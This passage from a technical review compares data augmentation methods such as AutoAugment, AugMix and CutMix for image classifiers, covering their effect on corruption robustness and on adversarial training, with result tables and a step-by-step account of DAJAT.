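On CIFAR-10-C, the reduced AutoAugment lowered error by 3 points and AugMix by more than 16. The gap was much narrower on ImageNet-C, where AutoAugment did better than AugMix on fog, brightness and especially pixelation. AugMix had its largest advantages on motion blur and zoom blur. Mintun and colleagues' work suggests that this is because AugMix overlays shifted copies of an image, which together look like a blur even though no single operation in AugMix blurs anything.

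Hendrycks and colleagues also tested the parts of AugMix separately on a WRN-40-2. The reduced AutoAugment had a CIFAR-10-C error of 23.9%, while drawing a random chain of the same operations for each image gave 17.0%. Adding the disagreement penalty to the random chains lowered the error to 14.7%, adding mixing instead lowered it to 13.1%, and adding both, which is the full method, lowered it to 11.2%. On ImageNet-C, however, AutoAugment did better than random choice, with an mCE of 72.7 compared with 76.1, so variety alone does not determine robustness.

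Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022) tested the overlap objection in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* by putting Brightness, Color, Contrast and Sharpness back into AugMix. The error on CIFAR-10-C stayed at 10.9%, and on CIFAR-100-C it fell only from 36.3% to 35.5%. Training with those four operations added almost nothing to AugMix's already varied mixture.

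They also found that AugMix leaves models vulnerable to perturbations at some frequencies. When a single weak wave was added to every CIFAR-10 test image, the error averaged 28% across waves and reached 83% for the worst one. When they included such waves among AugMix's operations, these errors fell to 9% and 15%, and the CIFAR-10-C error fell to 9.9%.

Wang and colleagues' AugMax, a successor to AugMix, chooses the mixing weights that most increase the network's loss. Together with new normalisation layers, it raised CIFAR-10-C accuracy from 89.1% to 92.1% on one network, but it lowered ImageNet-C mCE by only half a point.

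### Corruptions unlike the usual ones

Mintun and colleagues then built a test that the usual augmentations were less likely to have prepared a network for. They wrote 30 new corruptions and selected the ten furthest from the existing benchmark by their feature measure. The selection did not involve any of the augmentation methods they later tested. They set the severities so that a network trained with default augmentation had about the same error rate on the new test as on the old one. The table gives percentage errors for a WRN-40-2 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Patch Gaussian adds noise to a random square of each training image.

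| Training | CIFAR-10-C | New CIFAR-10 corruptions | ImageNet-C | New ImageNet corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 27.0 | 27.1 | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 19.4 | 21.0 | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| AugMix | 11.1 | 16.0 | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0 | 23.8 | 49.3 | 56.6 |

Every augmentation method did worse on the new corruptions, but AutoAugment lost the least. It kept about 80% of its improvement over the default on CIFAR-10 and 65% on ImageNet, while Patch Gaussian kept a third on CIFAR-10 and an eighth on ImageNet. This is the best evidence that AutoAugment's benefit does not come only from training on transformations similar to the test corruptions. AugMix still had lower errors than AutoAugment throughout.

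However, most of AutoAugment's advantage on ImageNet came from two of the ten corruptions, a type of noise and a checkerboard that hides parts of the image. Mintun and colleagues suggest that AutoAugment helps with the checkerboard because its geometric operations leave blank areas. Without those two corruptions, AutoAugment's error was 57.3%, against 57.4% for the default. It made no difference on single-frequency noise and did slightly worse than the default on concentric sine waves, which fits Yin and colleagues' warning about weak frequencies.

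By a rough estimate, more than half of AutoAugment's benefit on CIFAR-10-C may depend on the overlapping operations. AutoAugment lowered the error by 7.6 points for Mintun and colleagues, who apparently used the full policy, but by only 3.0 points for Hendrycks and colleagues, who used the same architecture and training settings without those operations. Removing them took away 16 of the policy's 50 operations, so the loss of variety may also explain part of the difference. Yin and colleagues removed only Brightness and Contrast and found a gain of 8.8 points on a larger network, so those two are unlikely to explain it.

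### Results from 2025 and 2026

The choice of test corruptions still affects the ranking of methods. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-C and on Mintun and colleagues' new corruptions. The mCE on ImageNet-C was 76.7 for ordinary training, 72.8 for AugMix and 70.3 for TrivialAugment, which draws at random from much the same operations as AutoAugment. On the new corruptions, the scores were 79.4, 74.8 and 75.5, which put AugMix slightly ahead. TrivialAugment includes the colour and contrast operations that AugMix leaves out, so this reversal is what we would expect if the overlap objection is right. TrivialAugment's improvement over ordinary training was still about 60% as large on the new corruptions as on ImageNet-C.

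Yang and colleagues' method has a similar limitation. During training, it keeps the parts of the network whose outputs change least under corruption and replaces the rest with altered copies of those it kept. Adding it to AugMix lowered the ImageNet-C score from 72.8 to 68.1 but raised the score on the new corruptions from 74.8 to 75.4. A modern training recipe with stronger augmentation and better optimisation brought a ResNet-50 to about 66 on both tests, lower than either augmentation method achieved alone.

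Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, offer a general theory of why augmentation helps. A flat minimum is a set of weights at which the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Yoo and Yoon argue that a small change to the weights has the same effect on the output as some small change to the input. A network with low loss on every image close to a training image should therefore also be at a flat minimum. They prove a bound on the network's error under changed conditions, which tightens as the low-loss region around the training images grows.

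They tested five augmentation methods but not AutoAugment. The most similar method they tested, RandAugment, led to flatter minima on CIFAR-10 by all three of their measures and lowered the CIFAR-10-C error from 30.5% to 19.7%. AutoAugment seems likely to give a similar result, since it uses similar operations and leaves 22% of images unchanged, but that result would not confirm the theory. The proof assumes that an augmentation can produce every possible image within some distance of the original, but AutoAugment's CIFAR-10 policy can produce fewer than a hundred versions of an image.

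The experiments don't fully support the theory's emphasis on nearby images either. AugMix produced far more images close to the originals than PixMix did, a related method that blends in other pictures, but PixMix had a lower error on CIFAR-10-C (10.6% versus 15.2%). The benefit also did not extend to adversarial attacks of the usual size. Under PGD with a bound of 8/255, the error on CIFAR-10 was 98.5% with ordinary training and 99.9% with RandAugment.

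## Adding AutoAugment directly to adversarial training

The simplest way to use AutoAugment against adversarial attacks is to add one of its published policies to the base augmentation and otherwise train adversarially as usual. Five papers from 2020 to 2022 report this experiment on CIFAR-10, with changes in robust accuracy ranging from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 10.

### Augmentation comes before the attack

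Adversarial training already alters every training image, so a trainer who adds augmentation has to decide which change comes first. The usual choice is to augment and then attack. Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, write the loss for an image $x$ and a randomly drawn augmentation $T$ as

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, T(x)+\delta, y)$$

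The attacker computes the perturbation $\delta$ for the augmented image, within the usual bound.

If the perturbation came first, the network would train on $T(x+\delta)$. Rebuffi and colleagues compared the two orders and found that augmenting first worked significantly better, because a later augmentation destroys much of the perturbation. CutMix, for example, pastes over part of it.

AutoAugment's operations would also interfere with the perturbation in other ways if applied after the attack. Posterize with four bits rounds every pixel value down to a multiple of 16, so a change of 8 either disappears or becomes 16. Contrast at its highest setting stretches a change of 8 to about 15, well outside the bound. Rotation turns the perturbation along with the image, but the network responds differently to the rotated image, so the perturbation is probably no longer the most harmful one. The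 network would then train against weaker attacks than it faces in testing, where nothing alters the perturbation after the attacker chooses it. Augmenting first adds no computation, since adversarial training already computes a new perturbation each time it uses an image.

### The conflicting results

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained a WRN-28-10 with Mądry's method for 200 epochs, without weight averaging. They trained two networks per setting, kept the weights that were most robust on 1,024 validation images, and tested the better network with a mixture of AutoAttack's PGD and MultiTargeted. AutoAugment lowered robust accuracy from 50.80% to 50.37%. This could be chance, since ten runs of the baseline had a standard deviation of 0.23 points. With 500,000 extra images from outside CIFAR-10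 in the training set, AutoAugment lowered robust accuracy from 58.41% to 56.57%. This loss is less likely to be chance, since it is about seven times the baseline's standard deviation.

An overlapping team tried again with TRADES, weight averaging and 400 epochs. Their preprint, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), reported that AutoAugment raised clean accuracy but reduced robust accuracy below the baseline's 54.44%, and showed the size of the loss only on a chart. Later that year, the appendix to their conference paper reported a robust accuracy of 55.68% for AutoAugment, 1.24 points above the same baseline. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.32% to 86.51%. CutMix still achieved higher robust accuracy, at 57.50%.

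Tack and colleagues reported the largest gain. They trained a PreAct-ResNet-18, a small network, with Mądry's method for 200 epochs and tested the final weights with 100 steps of PGD. AutoAugment raised robust accuracy from 44.86% with the base augmentation to 55.18%. It also lowered the average error on corrupted images from 24.0% to 23.4%.

Addepalli and colleagues found that adding AutoAugment worsened results on two networks. They trained with their faster variant of TRADES, which uses two attack steps instead of ten. It gradually raises the perturbation bound and also perturbs the weights, to make the training loss less sensitive to small weight changes. They tested with GAMA, an attack that gives scores within about half a point of AutoAttack's on their models.

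| Study | Network | Training | Weights tested | Attack | Base augmentation (%) | With AutoAugment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | Mądry's method, 200 epochs | best on validation images | PGD and MultiTargeted | 50.80 | 50.37 |
| Gowal and colleagues, extra images | WRN-28-10 | Mądry's method | best on validation images | PGD and MultiTargeted | 58.41 | 56.57 |
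| Rebuffi and colleagues, preprint | WRN-28-10 | TRADES, 400 epochs, weight averaging | best on validation images | PGD and MultiTargeted | 54.44 | lower |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, conference paper | WRN-28-10 | TRADES, 400 epochs, weight averaging | best on validation images | PGD and MultiTargeted | 54.44 | 55.68 |
| Tack and colleagues | PreAct-ResNet-18 | Mądry's method, 200 epochs | final | PGD, 100 steps | 44.86 | 55.18 |
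| Tack and colleagues | PreAct-ResNet-18 | TRADES, 200 epochs | final | AutoAttack | 46.32 | 46.03 |
| Addepalli and colleagues | ResNet-18 | two-step TRADES variant, 110 epochs | final | GAMA | 50.00 | 48.11 |
| Addepalli and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | two-step TRADES variant, 110 epochs | final | GAMA | 55.58 | 53.99 |

Clean accuracy rose or stayed level in all the comparisons without extra images. Where clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell slightly, the usual trade-off between the two could partly explain the loss. It cannot explain the conference paper's result, because both accuracies improved.

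### What explains the disagreement

Most of the gain that Tack and colleagues found depends on when they measured it. With the base augmentation, robust accuracy peaked at 52.67% and fell to 44.86% by the end of training, while AutoAugment finished at 55.18%. About 7.8 points of the 10.3-point final gap therefore come from avoiding robust overfitting, and only 2.5 from ending above the baseline's peak. Gowal's and Rebuffi's teams stopped early, which protected their baselines from most of this decline. The method of Addepalli and colleagues hardly overfits even with the base augmentation, where its final and best weights scored only about 0.1 points apart.

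Cutout also accounts for part of the gain. Tack and colleagues followed the original AutoAugment recipe, which includes Cutout. Training with Cutout but without the policy ended at 49.95%, about halfway between the base augmentation and AutoAugment. Rebuffi and colleagues and Addepalli and colleagues describe adding the policy to the base augmentation alone. Including Cutout would probably not have made the policy work for Addepalli and colleagues, because Cutout on its own raised the ResNet-18's robust accuracy only from 50.00% to 50.14%.

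AutoAugment's remaining 2.5-point lead over the early-stopped baseline is well outside the variation between runs, which was about 0.3 points for the baseline, but it might shrink under a stronger attack. Tack and colleagues also combined AutoAugment with a loss that rewards consistent predictions. At each model's best checkpoint, the combination beat the baseline by 4.7 points under PGD but by only 1.4 under AutoAttack. If AutoAugment alone behaves similarly, its lead under AutoAttack is probably less than a point. The protection against overfitting looks more reliable, since the combination's final weights scored 48.57% under AutoAttack, compared with 40.43% for the baseline's.

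Tack and colleagues attribute the conflict with earlier work to TRADES. They found that strong augmentation makes a TRADES-trained network much less confident in its predictions, and that AutoAugment then brings no gain. But Gowal's team found that AutoAugment made results worse even with Mądry's method, while the conference paper reports a gain with TRADES. The choice of training loss may therefore matter, but it cannot explain the pattern of results.

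Weight averaging is a better candidate for explaining the difference. Gowal and colleagues saw a small drop without it, while Rebuffi and colleagues saw a gain with it. CutMix follows the same pattern, performing slightly worse than the base augmentation without averaging and much better with it. For AutoAugment, however, the two experiments also differ in loss function, training length and activation function. The preprint also reported a drop with averaging, so averaging alone is not enough to produce a gain. A clean test would train with AutoAugment twice, with and without averaging, and keep everything else the same.

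Training length alone doesn't explain the conflicting results, since the preprint reported a loss after 400 epochs and Tack's team reported a gain after 200. Longer training did help on the ResNet-18, where AutoAugment changed robust accuracy by −1.9 points after 110 epochs, −0.4 after 200 and +1.2 after 400. It also helps these policies in ordinary classification.

Most of the results are consistent with AutoAugment having both a benefit and a drawback. It slows robust overfitting, but it also trains the network to handle images unlike those in the test. The benefit is largest when nothing else prevents overfitting, as in the first experiment by Tack and colleagues. When something else does, mostly the drawback remains. This would explain the losses that Addepalli and colleagues found, and why AutoAugment did more harm when Gowal and colleagues added 500,000 images. Rebuffi and colleagues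 reported that extra data of this kind makes robust overfitting disappear, and that adding it changed the effect of CutMix on the same network from a gain of 3.1 points to a loss of 1.0.

A further experiment with TRADES points the same way. Tack and colleagues trained with the base augmentation for 100 epochs, then with AutoAugment for another 100. The final network reached 48.50% under AutoAttack, about 2 points more than with either augmentation throughout. The switch coincides with the first learning rate drop in their schedule, so it introduces AutoAugment at about the time robust overfitting begins. Still, the baseline's best checkpoint reached 49.32%, so early stopping would have done at least as well. If AutoAugment helps by preventing robust overfitting, it is also odd that using it throughout did not improve the final TRADES network, since the baseline had lost 3 points to overfitting.

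The reversal between the preprint and the conference paper is harder to explain, since both used the same network, loss function, training length, averaging and attack. In a note added to the preprint, Rebuffi and colleagues wrote only that the newer papers improve results and clarity. RandAugment also went from a loss to a gain, reaching 55.46%, which suggests a common cause in the code or settings rather than an unlucky run. For the conference paper, the team took RandAugment from a different library, because in the original code operations such as Posterize could change images drastically even at a low overall strength. They may have revised their AutoAugment code too.

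The studies may also not all have used the same policy. Gowal and colleagues ran AutoAugment, RandAugment and AugMix with default settings and described all three as tuned mainly for ImageNet. If they used the ImageNet policy, about 7% of their training images would have been negatives, compared with under 1% with the CIFAR-10 policy.

### Do low-level features have to survive?

Rebuffi and colleagues proposed a general rule that augmentations for adversarial training need to preserve low-level features. With weight averaging, Cutout, CutMix and two similar methods gave clearly better robust accuracy than MixUp. CutMix leaves the pixels inside each piece unchanged, while MixUp changes colours and fine texture everywhere, and they inferred the rule from this difference. They also pointed out that Invert and Posterize, which change low-level features, are harmful.

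The ranking is sound, but it has other possible causes. MixUp and CutMix also differ in how varied their images are. In the preprint, the same team, Rebuffi and colleagues, took 10,000 images from each method and used a measure of visual similarity to find each image's nearest neighbour among the training set, the test set and the other augmented images. The nearest neighbour was a training image for 96% of MixUp images, 94% of Cutout images and 84% of CutMix images. They took this as a first explanation of CutMix's success, since its images add more to what the training set already contains. Both explanations predict that CutMix will beat MixUp, so that result doesn't show which is right.

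AutoAugment is a better test of whether augmentation must preserve low-level features, because most of its operations change colour or tone. If preserving them were necessary, adding the policy should lower robust accuracy. In the conference paper, adding it raised robust accuracy by 1.24 points, about as much as MixUp did. So preserving these features may still help, but it isn't required.

The results of Addepalli and colleagues don't fit the rule either. In their training, CutMix alone reached 41.57%, well below AutoAugment's 48.11% and the baseline's 50.00%. A modified network and training procedure raised CutMix to 47.65%, still below AutoAugment. Their set-up evidently suits CutMix badly, and MixUp (45.07%) and RandAugment (44.66%) also did poorly in it. So at least part of AutoAugment's shortfall there may come from a training method that works badly with any strong augmentation.

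Changing low-level features such as colour can also be useful in adversarial training. In one experiment by Gowal and colleagues, turning a random 20% of the training images grey raised robust accuracy from 50.80% to 51.49%. Adding random colour changes on top made little difference at low strengths, but at the highest strength robust accuracy fell to 49.51%. Tack and colleagues found that networks trained with Cutout still eventually overfitted, but adding colour changes prevented this.

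### One operation at a time

Two of the papers tested operations from AutoAugment's menu one at a time. Addepalli and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with each of four colour and tone operations and compared its robust accuracy with the 50.00% reached with the base augmentation. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with RandAugment restricted to one operation, at strengths 3 and 5, and compared each result with the median of all 15 operations they tested. The table gives the differences in robust accuracy, in percentage points.

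| Operation | ResNet-18, against base augmentation | WRN-28-10 at strength 3, against median | WRN-28-10 at strength 5, against median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | −3.58 | +0.98 | +0.59 |
| Contrast | −3.46 | +1.17 | +0.20 |
| Sharpness | −0.15 | −0.39 | +0.10 |
| Color | −0.13 | +0.39 | +0.68 |
| Equalize | – | +0.78 | +0.59 |
| AutoContrast | – | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| Solarize | – | −2.15 | +0.49 |
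| Posterize | – | −0.59 | −4.20 |
| Invert | – | −6.84 | −5.18 |
| Rotate | – | +0.20 | −0.39 |
| ShearX | – | 0.00 | −0.68 |
| TranslateX | – | +0.78 | −0.39 |

Most of the WRN-28-10 differences are tiny. The team's validation set has 1,024 images, so Contrast's lead of 1.17 points at strength 3 is a difference of 12 images. Invert's deficit of 6.84 points amounts to 70 images and is surely real.

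Changing low-level features does not separate the harmful operations from the harmless ones. Brightness, Contrast, Color and Equalize all change an image's colours or tones, and all four were above the median at both strengths, while the geometric operations were close to it. Solarize was harmful at one strength and harmless at the other. Invert and Posterize do support the hypothesis, but AutoAugment's CIFAR-10 policy hardly uses them. (Rebuffi and colleagues improved RandAugment by leaving out Invert, Posterize and Solarize.)

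Brightness and Contrast each lowered the ResNet-18's score by about 3.5 points, more than the whole AutoAugment policy did, but were among the better operations for the WRN-28-10. Their strength may be the reason. At the low end of AutoAugment's range, both operations shrink the differences between neighbouring pixels to a tenth of their original size. A 100-level step at an edge becomes a 10-level step, which an attacker who can change every pixel by 8 levels can erase completely. Color and Sharpness preserve most differences between light and dark, which would explain why they did so little harm. At a middle strength, Brightness and Contrast barely change the image, and if RandAugment's scale works like AutoAugment's, strength 5 is close to that point. This explanation is an inference from how the operations work, not a finding of either paper, and it depends on how strongly Addepalli and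 colleagues applied them.

If this explanation is right, these operations cause trouble because they make images harder to classify under attack. The attacker's allowance stays at 8 levels however faint the augmented image is, so a faint image gives the attacker a larger advantage. Faint images are a much smaller problem for an ordinary classifier, which is trained without an attacker.

Addepalli and colleagues also removed the shears, rotations and translations from AutoAugment, leaving only operations that change colour, tone or sharpness. Robust accuracy rose from 48.11% to 48.80%, and clean accuracy from 82.54% to 83.70%. If changes to low-level features caused the loss, accuracy should have fallen, because the geometric operations preserve those features far better than the operations that remained. But removing operations also makes a policy milder. If the researchers simply deleted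 them, the share of images the policy leaves unchanged would have risen from 22% to about 36%. Some of the geometric changes, such as shifts of 9 pixels, are also among the policy's hardest. The result is still 1.2 points below the base augmentation, so the remaining operations also do some harm.

### The domain-shift argument

Addepalli and colleagues explain AutoAugment's poor results by treating augmentation as a problem of moving between domains. The network learns from one distribution of images, the augmented ones (the source, $s$), and then has to work on another, the ordinary test images (the target, $t$). They use a bound that Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010. For a classifier $f$ from a family $\mathcal{F}$, with error $e_s$ on the source and $e_t$ on the target,

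$$e_t(f) \le e_s(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{F}\Delta\mathcal{F}}(s,t) + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{f' \in \mathcal{F}}\big[e_s(f') + e_t(f')\big]$$

The middle term measures the shift between the two distributions by how differently classifiers behave on them. If two networks in the family disagree on 10% of ordinary images but 40% of augmented ones, the shift term is at least 0.3, the difference between the two rates. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the family can achieve on both distributions.

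Augmentation can help or hurt through each term. Varied images reduce overfitting, so the network makes fewer errors on new images from the source. Drastic changes to the images increase the shift. A small network may be unable to do well on both distributions, which makes $\lambda$ large. Addepalli and colleagues argue that in ordinary training the benefit can outweigh these harms. Adversarial training is a harder task, so it needs a larger network to fit the same augmented images. It also increases the shift, because attacks work on pixels. AutoAugment's images differ from ordinary ones in their pixels even when they show the same objects, so the perturbations differ too.

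The claim about network size has some support. When Addepalli and colleagues switched from the base augmentation to AutoAugment, robust accuracy on images augmented with AutoAugment rose by 6.2 points for the ResNet-18 and 8.2 for the larger WRN-34-10. On ordinary images, it fell by 1.9 and 1.6 points. The larger network gained more and lost slightly less, although the 0.3-point difference on ordinary images is small enough to be noise.

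They also cite the experiments of Rebuffi and colleagues, where CutMix raised robust accuracy by 1.8 points on a ResNet-18, 3.1 on a WRN-28-10, 3.6 on a WRN-34-20, and 2.9 on a WRN-70-16, the largest of the four networks. Clean accuracy fell by 2.6 points on the ResNet-18 and rose by 1.2 on the WRN-70-16. CutMix's robustness benefit seems to grow with network size only up to a point.

The claim about shift is weaker, partly because it relies on an upper bound, which limits how large the error can be but doesn't determine its actual size. An augmentation with a bound of 90% may still give a lower error than one with a bound of 70%. A larger shift therefore allows more errors on the test images but doesn't mean they will occur.

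The bound is of little use for the measured errors. The ResNet-18 trained with AutoAugment had a robust error of 56.8% on AutoAugment's images (the source) and 51.9% on ordinary ones (the target). Because the target error was lower, the inequality would hold even if there were no shift. The two errors sum to 108.7%, less than the sum for the network trained with the base augmentation. Some other ResNet-18 might do far better on both distributions, but using 108.7% as the estimate of $\lambda$ gives a bound of at least 165%, which is uninformative because no error can exceed 100%.

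The bound also assumes two fixed distributions. In adversarial training, the attacker computes perturbations for the current network, so the distribution of attacked images changes with the classifier. Applying the bound to robust error would need an argument about how the attacks depend on $f$.

The researchers' own FID measurements also fit poorly with the idea that attacks widen the gap. AutoAugment's excess distance over the base augmentation shrinks under attack, from 13.60 to 10.34. If this excess caused the harm, clean accuracy should suffer more than robust accuracy, but clean accuracy rose by 0.1 points while robust accuracy fell by 1.9. These numbers weaken the argument but don't refute it, because FID is not the distance used in the bound. It compares features from a network trained on ordinary images, and a robust classifier may respond to quite different features.

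In a more practical test, Addepalli and colleagues made the training data more like the test data by including both images with the base augmentation and images with AutoAugment in every batch. The base augmentation alone still gave the best overall results on ordinary test images, so including many images close to the test distribution was evidently not enough. They concluded that the network also needs to process the two kinds of image differently, and used split batch normalisation to do this.

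## Training methods that use AutoAugment's diversity

Simply adding AutoAugment to adversarial training trains the network on one altered copy of an image at a time, and the loss does not connect different copies of the same image. Two methods connect them by creating several copies of each image in every training step, attacking each copy separately and penalising the network when its predictions for the copies differ. The two methods differ in which predictions they compare and whether they include a copy with only the base augmentation.

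### Matching the predictions for attacked copies

Tack and colleagues draw two random augmentations, $T_1$ and $T_2$, for each image $x$. Both come from AutoAugment, with the base augmentation and Cutout included. PGD then finds a separate perturbation for each copy, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, and the training loss is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2} L_{\text{adv}}(T_i(x), y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\Big(\hat f(T_1(x)+\delta_1;\tau)\,\Big\|\,\hat f(T_2(x)+\delta_2;\tau)\Big)$$

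The first term averages the usual adversarial loss over the two copies. That loss can be Mądry's, TRADES or another, so the method can be added to existing ones. The second term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which AugMix also uses as a penalty. Here it compares two predictions instead of three, so its maximum is about 0.69. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 in most of the experiments.

The temperature $\tau$ sharpens the predictions before the comparison. Adversarially trained networks are rarely confident, so two conflicting predictions may produce only a small penalty. If a network gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40% for one copy, and the reverse for the other, the divergence is only 0.020. With $\tau = 0.5$, the value Tack and colleagues chose, the percentages become 69 and 31, and the divergence rises to 0.076. However, sharpening raised robust accuracy only slightly, from 55.79% to 56.38%.

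Tack and colleagues use a measurement to justify comparing attacked images, even though the two perturbations are unrelated. In 77.45% of successful attacks, the network's wrong answer was the class it had ranked as the most likely wrong one for the unattacked image. For example, if that class is "dog" for a picture of a cat, a successful attack will usually make the network classify the picture as a dog. The direction of the attack therefore reflects what the image resembles, and rotating or recolouring the image shouldn't change that.

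They tested the idea by training a PreAct-ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with Mądry's method and AutoAugment, adding the penalty in different places. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Penalty | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.41 | 55.18 |
| On differences between unattacked copies | 88.01 | 53.11 |
| On differences between attacked copies | 86.45 | 56.38 |

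Matching the unattacked copies gave the highest clean accuracy and the lowest robust accuracy. Attacking only one of the two copies hardly helped, at 53.20%. Matching the attacked copies improved both accuracies. The robust gain was only 1.2 points, but it is probably not due to chance, because five runs of the full method averaged 56.24% with a standard deviation of 0.22.

This comparison used only PGD, which can be misleading for this kind of penalty. When Tack and colleagues replaced the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the Kullback–Leibler divergence in experiments with TRADES, accuracy under PGD was 53.58%, above the 50.83% of plain TRADES, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.32% to 43.25%. The network's average confidence on clean images was only 0.37, compared with more than 0.56 for the other versions. The Jensen–Shannon version did better than plain TRADES under both attacks.

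### What the loss adds to the augmentation

Tack and colleagues also added the parts of their method one at a time. The last column gives the average error on CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of corruption.

| Training | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Error on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base augmentation | 44.86 | 24.03 |
| With Cutout | 49.95 | 24.05 |
| With AutoAugment, including Cutout | 55.18 | 23.38 |
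| With AutoAugment and the penalty | 56.38 | 22.06 |

Cutout contributes 5.1 points of the 11.5-point gain under PGD, the AutoAugment policy 5.2 and the penalty 1.2. On corruptions, however, the penalty accounts for most of the gain, 1.3 of 2.0 points. AutoAugment alone lowered the error on 13 of the 19 corruptions, and adding the penalty lowered it further on every one.

With TRADES, by contrast, the whole gain depended on the penalty. AutoAugment alone had not improved final accuracy under AutoAttack, but AutoAugment with the penalty raised it to 47.68%. Early stopping with the base augmentation still did better, reaching 49.32%, which was slightly above even the full method's best checkpoint at 49.01%.

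The method's best result is on a larger network, WRN-34-10. Used there with Mądry's method, it raised the best checkpoint's accuracy from 51.24% to 54.08% under AutoAttack and from 87.55% to 89.93% on clean images. Early stopping cannot explain that gain. On CIFAR-100 with the smaller network, the best checkpoint improved by only 0.14 points under AutoAttack but by 4.5 points on clean images.

Tack and colleagues also tested their networks on attacks not used in training. An $\ell_2$ bound limits the square root of the summed squared changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. An $\ell_1$ bound limits the sum of the absolute changes. With a limit of 2000/255, for example, an attacker could change nearly eight of the 3,072 values from 0 to 255. The table compares their method with plain adversarial training and with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP),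 which prevents robust overfitting without AutoAugment. During training, AWP shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss. All figures are accuracies in percent at the end of training, and the attack is PGD unless another is listed.

| Test | Mądry's method | With AWP | With AutoAugment and the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 84.57 | 80.34 | 86.45 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 44.86 | 55.39 | 56.38 |
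| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255, AutoAttack | 40.43 | 49.60 | 48.57 |
| $\ell_2$, 150/255 | 52.56 | 61.39 | 65.81 |
| $\ell_2$, 300/255 | 25.68 | 36.05 | 36.87 |
| $\ell_1$, 2000/255 | 45.96 | 56.30 | 58.66 |
| $\ell_1$, 4000/255 | 36.85 | 48.37 | 50.79 |

AWP achieves between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the large gains over plain adversarial training on the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, so most of the improvement seems to come from preventing robust overfitting, which had damaged the baseline. The remaining lead over AWP may be partly due to clean accuracy, which is 6 points higher. Under AutoAttack, AWP is ahead by a point.

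Attacking two copies of each image doubles the computation per epoch, but when Tack and colleagues halved the number of epochs to 100, accuracy under AutoAttack fell only from 48.57% to 48.50%.

Unlike these experiments, *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested the penalty with the base augmentation alone, retraining the method as a baseline with only cropping and flipping. On a ResNet-18, the penalty raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.72%, averaged over three runs. On a WRN-28-10, it made little difference (50.96% without the penalty and 50.83% with it). The 2.8-point gain that Tack and colleagues saw on a large network therefore probably depends on AutoAugment, although the two studies also used different networks and training lengths.

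Other forms of consistency training do well without AutoAugment. In *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2022) use a running average of the network's weights as a "teacher" and penalise the difference between the teacher's prediction for the unattacked image and the network's prediction for the attacked one. Their ResNet-18, trained with only crops and flips, reached 50.75% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 46.96% for Mądry's method and 49.16% in their own run of the method by Tack and colleagues. Weight averaging helps here too, but the gap between training and test robustness was almost as small when Zhang and colleagues tested the network without averaging.

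### DAJAT step by step

Addepalli and colleagues attributed AutoAugment's poor results to the shift between training and test images. Their method, Diverse Augmentation based Joint Adversarial Training (DAJAT), therefore uses a copy of each training image that stays close to the test images in every training step.

Tack and colleagues had tried something similar, but when they attacked one base copy and two AutoAugment copies and applied their penalty to all three, robust accuracy ended at 48.08% instead of 56.38%. They concluded that the penalty should exclude base copies. Their paper doesn't specify which copies the classification loss covered. If it covered only the base copy, as in AugMix, robust overfitting on the base copies could explain the result.

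DAJAT processes the two kinds of copy differently. A training step works as follows:

1. The program makes one copy of each image with the base augmentation and $T$ copies with AutoAugment followed by the base augmentation. $T$ ranges from one to three, and two is the main setting.
2. The base copy goes through one set of batch normalisation layers and the AutoAugment copies through another. All copies share the rest of the network.
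3. The program attacks each copy in two steps, looking for the perturbation that changes the network's prediction most. The perturbation bound rises linearly during training, so it is 4/255 halfway through and reaches 8/255 at the end.
4. The program shifts the weights as in AWP, using only the loss on the base copy to save time.
5. It calculates the gradient of the full loss at the shifted weights and uses it to update the original ones.

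The loss, with the weight shift left out for readability, is

$$\frac{1}{T+1}\Big[L_{\text{TR}}(x_{\text{base}}, y) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} L_{\text{TR}}(x_{\text{auto}(t)}, y)\Big] + \mathrm{JS}\big(f(x_{\text{base}}), f(x_{\text{auto}(1)}), \dots, f(x_{\text{auto}(T)})\big)$$

where $L_{\text{TR}}$ is the TRADES loss. In the experiments, Addepalli and colleagues multiplied the divergence by a factor between 1 and 3.

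At test time, the network uses only the normalisation layers trained on base copies, together with averaged weights, so it is the same size and speed as a normally trained network. The second set of layers adds less than 0.1% to the number of parameters during training.

DAJAT's divergence compares predictions for unattacked copies. Doing this lowered robust accuracy by 2 points in Tack and colleagues' experiments, but in DAJAT the divergence raised clean accuracy by about one point and changed robust accuracy by less than 0.2 points in either direction. The TRADES loss may explain the difference, though neither paper tests this. The loss's second term already ties the prediction for each attacked copy to the prediction for the same copy before the attack, so if the unattacked predictions agree, the attacked ones should roughly agree too.

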